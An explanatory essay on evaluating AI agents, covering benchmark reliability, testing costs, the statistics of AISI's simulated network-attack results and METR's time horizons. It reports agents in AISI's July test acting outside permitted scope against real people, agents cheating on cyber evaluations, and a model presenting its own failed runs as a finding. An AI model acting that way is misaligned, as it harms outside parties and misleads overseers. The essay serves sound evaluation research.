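In some benchmarks, an agent has to make a program faster, so the machine affects the grading as well as the run. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined three of these benchmarks without running any agent. Each task comes with a reference patch, a known code change meant to speed up the program. The researchers replayed all 740 patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same memory and number of virtual processors but used different generations of Intel and AMD chips, which Google introduced between 2019 and 2025.

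For each task, the team checked whether the patched program beat the original in all twelve replays. They also checked whether it always met the rule the benchmark's designers had used to admit the task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time | Typical spread between replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% | 3.8 points |
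| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.4 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% | 2.4 points |

SWE-Perf did worst even though its timings varied least. Its reference patches hardly change the running time, so a small shift in timing can erase the gain. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the benchmark measures speed by timing the projects' existing unit tests. *SWE-Opt* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, likewise argues that those tests weren't designed to be sensitive to performance. An agent could submit the reference patch itself and show a gain on one machine but not on another. More repeats on one machine would make its timing more precise, but wouldn't show whether the gain holds on a different processor.

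GSO's low count means something different, because its patches typically cut the running time by more than half. Its rule generally requires a speed-up of at least 1.2 times on every one of a task's selected tests, so one test falling short in one replay disqualifies the task. A task that met the rule 95% of the time would pass all twelve independent replays only 54% of the time. Most of the 63 GSO tasks that missed the standard still have reference patches that beat the original program every time, and these tasks may be good enough to distinguish a useful patch from a useless one.

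Six of the 740 tasks didn't complete in every replay, three of them because of missing data or software. Another depended on a processor instruction that didn't work on every machine.

### Containment

A sandbox also has to protect people and systems outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limits on the agent's tools, barriers between the sandbox and the host computer, and network controls. In July 2026 it ran seven models on simulated computer networks, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted outside the permitted scope in ways directed at real people and organisations. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. No agent broke out of the sandbox, because the test deliberately allowed internet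 access.

The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely between models. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none were among the 44 with the other five models. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is hard to generalize because the runs were not independent. Some agents used things that an earlier agent had left on a public website, where resetting the sandbox couldn't remove them. AISI also found that errors in the task prompt had led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents in other runs went out of scope with correct instructions.

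AISI is now adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task is solvable by the intended route. It gives no cost figures. Building the system is a one-time expense. Apollo Research, which tests models for safety risks, switched to AISI's free testing software partly for features, including secure sandboxes, that AISI quotes it as saying "would take us months to build ourselves". Other costs recur, because a monitor that uses a language model adds tokens to every run, and each false alarm that stops a run means paying for another. After the July incident, AISI stopped all related tests and had experts and automated tools review the full set of runs.

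Tighter isolation can also bias the score. AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. An agent without those tools may look less capable than it is, and a test for dangerous capabilities would then understate the risk. Testers could measure the effect by running the same tasks under both sets of rules, but that takes many runs. With 122 independent runs split evenly between the two and a success rate near one half, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 25 percentage points or more.

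## What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and other agent benchmarks cost

More tasks, repeat runs and checks on a second set of machines all cost money. The most detailed public record of testing costs comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the Princeton-led project whose testing software the last section described. Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. They usually ran each agent only once per task because they couldn't afford repeats.

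The paper's appendix lists 184 evaluations, each of one agent on one whole benchmark, with costs ranging from 12 cents to $1,790. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 account for 15% of the evaluations but 46% of the total cost. Three benchmarks account for about three-quarters of the total cost: GAIA, SWE-bench Verified Mini (a sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified) and Online Mind2Web (300 tasks on live websites).

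### Model price, scaffold and token budget

Model providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. The model fees for an evaluation are therefore

cost = tasks × runs per task × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

where the token counts are averages per run. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1, $1.25 with GPT-5 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A million output tokens cost $75, $10 and $0.40.

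The scaffold has a large effect on token counts because it resends the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds s tokens, a run of n steps uses about sn²/2 input tokens. With 2,000 tokens per step, 30 steps use 0.9 million input tokens and 60 steps use 3.6 million, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the input cost. At the prices above, the input for the 60-step run would cost $54 with Opus 4.1 and $4.50 with GPT-5. Many providers reduce this effect by discounting text the model has recently read. Kapoor and colleagues' figures for SWE-Agent, one of their coding scaffolds, leave out this discount and are therefore too high.

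Agents with similar scores can cost very different amounts to run. The table shows three examples. The GAIA figures come from the leaderboard's page on an OpenAI model, *o3 Medium (April 2025)*.

| Benchmark | Cheaper agent | More expensive agent | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5 in SeeAct: 42.3%, $171 | Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use: 40.0%, $1,577 | 9 |
| GAIA | o3 in Open Deep Research: 32.7%, $136 | o3 in the team's general-purpose scaffold: 28.5%, $2,829 | 21 |
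| SciCode | o4-mini without tools: 9.2%, $1.74 | o3 with tools: 9.2%, $111 | 64 |

Most of the ninefold cost gap on Online Mind2Web is due to the scaffold. Sonnet 4 cost 6.4 times as much in Browser-Use as in SeeAct, but within SeeAct it cost only 1.4 times as much as GPT-5. Moving from SeeAct to Browser-Use raised Sonnet 4's accuracy by three points, but it lowered GPT-5's from 42% to 32% and raised GPT-5's cost from $171 to $736.

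On each of the nine benchmarks, at least one cheaper agent matched or outscored the most expensive one. But a tester who chooses a cheaper scaffold to save money may underestimate the model. The team's general-purpose scaffold cost less than a specialised one in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the specialised scaffolds usually scored higher.

A larger token budget doesn't reliably raise the score. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 cases and found no improvement in 21 of them. Those 21 include ties, so their abstract overstates the result when it says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. Hugging Face's article repeats the claim. Many of the differences are probably noise, because each setting had only one run and the smallest benchmark had 33 tasks. The higher setting allowed Claude models only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the comparison shows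 little about much larger budgets.

These prices are now out of date. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the November 2026 price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about half what Opus 4.1 cost a year earlier. The cost of an evaluation also depends on which price list the tester uses. An early version of the leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page lists one evaluation of DeepSeek R1 at $5.47, while the paper gives $73.19 for what appears to be the same evaluation, with the same accuracy of 30.3%. Token counts are a better record than dollar costs because anyone can apply new prices to them later.

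### Eight runs instead of one

Hugging Face calculates that running each task eight times would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000. The cost of the GAIA evaluation would rise from $2,829 to about $22,600.

The GAIA figure is an extreme case. Eight runs of the same model in Open Deep Research would cost about $1,090, and eight runs of the paper's median-cost GAIA evaluation, at $122 each, would cost about $980. The two Claude Opus models would account for almost half of the $320,000. Most comparisons may also need fewer than eight runs. If two or three are enough to estimate the within-task variance, as Zhou and colleagues found for programming problems, the whole leaderboard would cost between $80,000 and $120,000.

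A change in a score is hard to interpret without repeated runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard paper reports a score of 54% for Opus 4.1 in SWE-Agent on the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini, while the current leaderboard lists 68%. If the within-task variance is 0.10, the difference between two runs of 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. The 14-point gap therefore suggests that something besides luck changed, but one run of each is not enough to confirm it.

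Cost also affects which models get tested. Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected to pay about $20,000. That estimate seems to cover four evaluations: two scaffolds, each with two reasoning settings. The four they ran with Sonnet 4 cost $3,760. Opus 4.1 cost five times as much per token, so the same number of tokens would have cost about $18,800.

Mistakes also raise the cost. The team spent $1,000 on customer service runs with a benchmark's official scaffold, then had to discard all the results after discovering that the scaffold's worked examples came from the test itself.

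### Processor time and graders

The leaderboard's cost column covers only model fees. Some tests also need expensive hardware, such as graphics processors for training AI models. Hugging Face's estimates below, from April 2026, assume $1.50 an hour for an A10 graphics processor and $2.50 for an H100, which is much more powerful.

OpenAI's MLE-bench consists of 75 competitions from the data science website Kaggle, in which the agent trains machine-learning models. Each attempt lasts 24 hours on one A10 GPU, so a single pass through the benchmark takes 24 × 75 = 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700. OpenAI's o1-preview also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens per pass, bringing the total to about $5,500. At Fable 5.2's prices, those tokens would cost $1,620 instead of about $2,800, but the total would fall by only about a fifth because the GPUs would cost the same.

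METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, built RE-Bench to compare agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks. Each attempt lasts up to eight hours on one to six H100 processors, so a pass through the suite takes 56 to 336 processor-hours and costs $140 to $840. The human comparison probably cost far more. Experts made 71 attempts, or up to 568 hours of work, which would come to $56,800 at $100 an hour. METR has to pay for the human comparison only once, but it has to pay for processor time whenever it tests a new agent.

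Designers can keep such costs down by tightly limiting how much money and time an agent can use. ResearchGym, a test in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning research, allows $10 of model fees and 12 to 24 hours on one processor per task. Three attempts at each of its five tasks cost between $540 and $1,260. However, the test can't measure what an agent would achieve with more money or time.

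Grading can also be a large part of the cost. OpenAI's PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its grading schemes contain 8,316 criteria, so a second model does the grading. Runs with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading with the smaller o3-mini adds $66 per paper, or $1,320, and processor time brings the total to about $9,500. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600, about twice the cost of the runs. OpenAI also offers a version that grades the agent's code without executing it. This version halves the cost of the runs and reduces grading to $10 per paper, but it doesn't check whether the code reproduces the results.

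Some tasks need human graders. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marks the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) acknowledge in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this takes more work than most benchmarks, but it can be worthwhile. In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, but set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An automatic check that the experiment had run and the report was complete could easily have missed this mistake.

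In a second round in November, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hand grading therefore revealed a difference that was largely absent from the results of cheaper tests.

Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of human grading. If an expert earns $100 an hour and takes an hour to mark each run, grading adds $100 per run, more than 50 times the leaderboard's average cost per run. Marking eight runs on each of 20 tasks for six models would take 960 hours, or about half a year of full-time work.

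### Falling prices and longer tasks

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, getting the same scores as the leaderboard would cost about $3,100 after a year instead of $40,000, and eight runs per task would cost about $25,000.

On CORE-Bench, Kapoor and colleagues list Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, at 51% for $412, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the following month, at 62% for $68. Sonnet 4.5 also had a better scaffold, so cheaper tokens don't fully explain the difference.

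A new frontier model needs harder tests than the last one did, and these tests use more tokens. Claude Opus 5's Terminal-Bench run used 6.5 billion tokens, 2.6 times as many as all the runs in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard paper combined (2.5 billion). At Fable 5.2's input price, 6.5 billion tokens would cost $52,000 before any discounts for repeated text.

Different methods of analysing METR's data lead to opposite conclusions about whether the best agents are becoming more expensive relative to people. METR summarises an agent's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the agent is predicted to succeed at it half the time. When METR raises the budget per task, an agent's horizon grows at first and then levels off. One measure of the cost of peak performance is the budget at which the horizon has nearly stopped growing, divided by the horizon.

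By this measure, o3 cost about $350 per hour of human work at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, compared with $120 for a human engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, so the cost of peak performance may be rising exponentially, and faster than the tasks are getting longer. This evidence is weak because it covers few models and because METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, a particularly expensive model.

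More fundamentally, the budget is a ceiling that most runs never reach. It has to be high enough for the longest tasks the agent can pass, which are much longer than its horizon, and dividing the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours overstates the hourly cost. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but achieving a horizon in that range required a budget of more than $10 per task.

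By one calculation, successful runs near each model's horizon cost about 3% as much as human labour for current frontier models, with no upward trend as models improved. Counting only successes favours cheap runs. Including failures raises the percentage for some of the older reasoning models, but there is still no upward trend.

The 3% figure is the better guide to whether companies can afford to use agents. Testing could still become expensive, because a tester pays the full dollar amount. If human work costs $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 per hour of task length, or about $7 for a two-hour task and $144 for a 40-hour one. In the same data, horizons doubled about every three months. If test tasks lengthened at the same rate, the cost of a run would rise roughly 12- to 16-fold a year, even after accounting for falling token prices.

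Testers looking for the limit of a model's abilities also have to pay for failed attempts. They need a generous budget to find out whether an agent would have succeeded with more time, and METR continues until performance has levelled off. The cost of testing a new frontier model therefore depends mostly on growth in task length and token use. The 13-fold annual fall matters more for repeating older tests, such as checking whether a small, cheap model can now do what only the best models could do a year ago.

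### Who can afford to test

Hugging Face argues that these costs are making it hard for outsiders to check developers' claims. Academics, government institutes and journalists are limited by money before they are limited by technical ability, so reliable results on the most expensive tests come mainly from the companies that built the models. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so $320,000 for repeated tests would be less than 1% of that.

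I think the argument is right about the most expensive tests but too broad for agent testing in general. A university-led team ran the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and two or three runs per task would cost no more than many research grants. The article mentions that AISI has run agents for millions of steps, so government institutes aren't in the same position as journalists. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat this testing for every major release, with long tasks, several runs of each, and human graders where needed.

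Spending limits can also constrain testing. Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month, even for customers in its highest tier. The leaderboard's Opus evaluations alone cost about $17,000 and would have taken more than three months under that limit. Kapoor and colleagues note that larger tests needed special approval.

Free access to models would remove the largest cost of tests like those on the leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues already receive free credits from OpenAI and Google. But credits don't cover human graders or hardware, and they leave outside testers dependent on the companies whose models they test. A developer could reduce this dependence by committing in advance to a fixed amount of access, whatever the results.

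Hugging Face mainly proposes that groups share the full records of their runs. Different groups often pay for nearly identical tests and publish only a final score, so nobody else can reuse the results. The EvalEval Coalition, which works on evaluation methods, has created a common format for such records, called Every Eval Ever. The leaderboard's records are also public, but encrypted to keep web scrapers from collecting the answers. Researchers who have these records don't need to pay for the runs again to regrade them, look for scoring errors or study why agents fail.

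However, old records can't show how a new model would perform. Hugging Face cites NAS-Bench-101, for which researchers used more than 100 years of processor time to train neural networks so that others could look up the results. This worked because the list of networks was fixed in advance, whereas developers keep releasing new AI models. Hugging Face also claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening tests combined. Reusing results this way would at most halve costs, but by Hugging Face's own figures, choosing fewer tasks can cut the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

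Public funding could pay for new runs as well as for processors and graders. The article's only hint of this is its remark that outside checks will remain incomplete "unless someone subsidizes the cost directly". Philanthropic funders and Princeton programmes currently pay for the leaderboard. It has grown to 26,597 runs, but the team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. A single grant could pay for repeats of the existing tests, but keeping up with new models would require funding every year.

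## Ten attempts per model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack

For its hardest hacking tests, AISI gives each model a few very long attempts at one task, whereas the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spread its budget over thousands of fairly short runs. The best known of these tasks is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. An agent can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, more than 200 times the average in the 60,000-run coding study.

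Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI's May post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gave the figure as 3 of 10. The same post reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

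In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It finished in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, according to CAISI (2026). By then the leading US models were averaging 28.5 steps, and the most capable models had finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

### How uncertain the success rates are

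The usual formula for a proportion works badly with ten results. For 2 successes in 10, it gives a standard error of 12.6 points and a 95% interval from −5% to 45%, although a success rate can't be negative. The formula computes the standard error from the observed rate, which may be far from the true one. The Wilson method instead considers every possible true rate and works out the standard error that each would imply. Its interval contains all the rates for which the observed result is within 1.96 standard errors. For an observed rate p̂ in n runs, with z = 1.96, the limits are

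(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, this is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or 11% to 60%. The table compares the two methods.

| Model | Finished | Usual formula | Wilson method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% |
| GPT-5.5, as first reported | 2 of 10 | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% |
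| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% |
| Highest result by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% |

The Wilson intervals are so wide that it hardly matters whether GPT-5.5 finished two or three times. They also cover only repeated attempts on this network, and results on another could be quite different. The newer Mythos checkpoint, for example, finished 6 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones but 3 of 10 at Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system.

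### Comparing 3 of 10 with 6 of 10

The newer Mythos checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of its 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* contrasted this with "only 3 out of 10" for the earlier version, and AISI described the newer results as stronger.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. The two checkpoints together had 9 successes in 20 runs. If they were equally good, any 9 of the 20 runs were equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 167,960 ways to choose 9 runs from 20, and in 62,120 of them the split between the checkpoints is 6 to 3 or more uneven, in either direction. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the checkpoints were equally good, is therefore 0.37.

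Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, but a less conservative test based on standard errors still gives a p-value of 0.18. The newer checkpoint would have needed at least 9 successes to be significantly better than a checkpoint with 3, using Fisher's test and the usual 0.05 threshold.

Despite the high p-value, the checkpoints may not be equally good. An approximate 95% interval for the change in the success rate runs from −12 to +60 points, which includes both no improvement and a very large one. Even if the true rates were exactly 30% and 60%, ten runs of each would produce a significant result only 12% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 40 to 50 runs of each. The newer checkpoint is probably better, partly because it also finished Cooling Tower, which the first never did. But the results on The Last Ones are weak evidence that the success rate doubled.

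Larger gaps are easier to confirm. Kimi K3's 1 success in 10 attempts differs significantly from 7 in 10 (p = 0.02), but not quite from 6 in 10 (p = 0.06).

### What one success establishes

A single success shows that a model can complete the whole attack under the test's conditions. A model might guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, but it is very unlikely to guess its way through 32 dependent steps. More runs would show how often the model succeeds. Ten failures are less conclusive, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time.

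CAISI concludes from Kimi K3's one success that the model is capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone has directed it to do so and given it initial access. Even repeated success in this test can't show that a model would get through a well-defended network, because the simulated network has no defenders or defensive software, agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately included a route to the goal. For the US models, the testers also switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests.

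An agent can also pass by exploiting a flaw in the test, without having the skill the test is meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a conclusion depends on a single run, someone should read that run's transcript.

Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry. At 11% per attempt, the bottom of the interval for the first Mythos checkpoint, an attacker making ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 68% of the time. At 60%, at least one attempt would almost always succeed. The difference matters more for an attacker who gets only one attempt, perhaps because a failure would alert the defenders.

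### Counting steps

Pass-or-fail results can't distinguish between models that never finish. Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps on average, but if only full completions counted, it would score the same as GPT-4o, a much older model that made little progress. Counting completed steps also provides more information from each run, because it shows how far the agent got.

Over the same 20 runs, the number of steps completed gives stronger evidence of a difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 than the number of full completions does. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and Opus 4.6 in none, a gap that chance would produce about one time in five (p = 0.21). Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. AISI's chart gives only the averages and the best and worst runs, but a minimum spread for Mythos Preview can be calculated from the published figures. Three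 of its runs reached all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Even if all seven had stopped at the same point, the ten runs would have a standard deviation of about 7 steps, and their average would have a standard error of 2.2. If Opus 4.6's runs varied by the same amount, chance would produce a six-step gap about one time in 15.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps combines three complete attacks with seven runs that typically ended much earlier. Its failed runs got only slightly further on average than Opus 4.6's, so much of the difference between the two models' averages comes from the three complete attacks.

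Counting steps also treats them as equally difficult, which they aren't. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If one hard step comes before four easy ones, a small improvement that gets an agent past the hard step can raise its score by five, while an equally important improvement elsewhere in the attack might add only one.

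Because the steps form a chain, an agent that gets stuck on one isn't tested on the later ones. The first Mythos checkpoint failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary IT systems in that network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI also cautions that an agent may stall because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going, and the step count alone isn't enough to tell which.

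AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. The share of runs that reach each milestone would show where agents get stuck, which the average doesn't. Testers can also use stage-by-stage results to estimate the chance of finishing, as Google DeepMind has done.

### Longer runs or more of them

In AISI's April results, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Three older models, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5, each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. If the spread between runs stays the same, going from 15 runs to five makes the standard error of the average 1.7 times as large. The shaded band on AISI's chart extends from the worst run to the best, so it tends to be narrower with five runs than with 15, which can make the average look more certain when it is less so.

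One run of 100 million tokens uses as many tokens as ten runs of 10 million. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A hundred runs of 10 million tokens would therefore give a precise estimate of zero for the success rate at that budget, but no information about the success rate at 100 million. Testers can also get the information from shorter runs out of a long one, by checking how far the agent had got at 10 or 30 million tokens.

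On some other tests, splitting the tokens between several runs makes at least one success more likely. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, averaging over six models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the chance of at least one success rose from 42% with one long run to 61% with ten short ones. It rose from 66% to 72% on Terminal-Bench and from 62.5% to 65.3% on the mathematics test FrontierMath. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs on Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, probably because it made better use of the extra tokens in long runs.

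Full-length runs cost less than you might expect from their token counts. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Opus price is about 85 cents per million tokens, presumably that low because repeated text is discounted. Ten runs of Opus 4.6 would cost about $850, roughly half what Kapoor and colleagues paid to run Sonnet 4 once through the 300 tasks of Online Mind2Web with the more expensive scaffold.

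At $85 per run, 40 to 50 runs for each of two models would cost $6,800 to $8,500. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview's price could be five times that of an Opus model, which would bring the total to between $34,000 and $42,500. A government institute could afford this for an important comparison, but the cost would add up if it ran this many attempts for every model on every simulated network.

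AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that time is also limited, because models are released rapidly and tests are getting longer. The paper introduces software that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, which saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs on public benchmarks. The savings would be much smaller with ten runs per model, because the estimate is still imprecise after the tenth. The software also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because the purpose of a test for dangerous capabilities can be to find a single rare success.

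The number of runs also affects estimates of what an attack costs. The security company Irregular recommends dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. An agent that costs $85 per run and finishes 3 times in 10 would cost $283 per success. If its true success rate is anywhere between 11% and 60%, the long-run cost per success could be between about $140 and $790.

### When the score is still rising at the limit

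If an agent is still making progress when it runs out of tokens, its score is a lower bound on what it could do with more. In April, Mythos Preview was still completing more steps at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. The Wilson interval's upper limit of 60% applies only to the success rate at 100 million tokens, and the rate at a billion could be higher.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested five models on The Last Ones with five runs each. They measured how much each model's average score rose between 50 and 100 million tokens and converted this to a rate per tenfold increase in tokens. They counted a curve as having levelled off if the rate was below one percentage point. Three models' scores were still rising. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and the newer Mythos checkpoint at a high one.

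With five runs, this rule depends on very small differences. The runs have 160 steps between them, so one more step in one run raises the average score by 0.6 percentage points. A gain of that size over a doubling of the budget is equivalent to about 2 points per tenfold increase, which is above the threshold. A model therefore counts as still rising if any of its five runs gains even one step after 50 million tokens.

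The newer Mythos checkpoint's curve may also have levelled off partly because some runs had already completed every step, so only the unfinished runs could raise the average. In its post on the same checkpoint, AISI still expects improvement beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. The evidence for further improvement is stronger for the models whose scores were still rising than for this checkpoint.

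Other hacking tests give better evidence that small budgets understate agents' abilities, because they include many tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave agents 10 to 50 times the usual budgets on sets of shorter, separate tasks. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. By that pattern, going from 50 to 100 million tokens would add about as much as going from 5 to 10 million, but would use ten times as many extra tokens. At the 50-million limit, runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI says it had enough runs to show that larger budgets help, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

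This matters for safety decisions because a developer may promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. A test with the smaller budget might not show that the model had reached that level.

Low token budgets affect the longest tasks most. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run of each task with the time a skilled human would need, and found that token use rises almost in proportion to that time. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The 30-million-token minimum for The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, fits this pattern. Raising one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task it could complete with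 an 80% success rate from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

Larger budgets help more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that going beyond the usual published budgets added about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but only 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, two coding tests whose usual budgets were already large. On a set of medical questions, scores stopped rising within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Agents can often do this when hacking, so a low score from a small budget is particularly unreliable there.

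### Twelve successes on a harder network

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents acted against real people and organisations in July. It was ready to resume most testing by the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI has also built harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal.

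In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

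For 12 successes in 12 runs, the Wilson interval is 76% to 100%, much narrower than any of the intervals for The Last Ones. A very large difference between two models also takes few runs to confirm. If another model had failed all three of its runs, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.002.

However, Thesis9 reports that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so the interval applies to a somewhat easier task than AISI intended. AISI would have to fix the error and run the model again to find out how much the head start mattered. Because the model succeeded so consistently, a few new attempts would show whether it can still solve the network, though not whether it would do so every time.

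## METR's time horizon estimates and the shortage of long tasks

AISI's success rates on The Last Ones apply to one simulated network. METR tests agents on about 230 tasks and summarises the results as a 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's regularly updated web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers models released since 2019. The estimate depends most on tasks of about the length at which the agent starts to fail. By early 2026 the best models could do most of the suite, and METR had few tasks long enough to show where they started to fail.

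### From passes and failures to hours

The current suite has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are very short software tasks, 157 come from HCAST (a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks), and five come from RE-Bench. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. The tasks belong to 79 families of one to 20 similar tasks each.

To estimate how long a task takes people, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that a task typically had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an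 expert's estimate.

Each agent attempts each task six to eight times, and a script marks every run as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the agent's results. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since the chance is one half when t equals h. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The software looks for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

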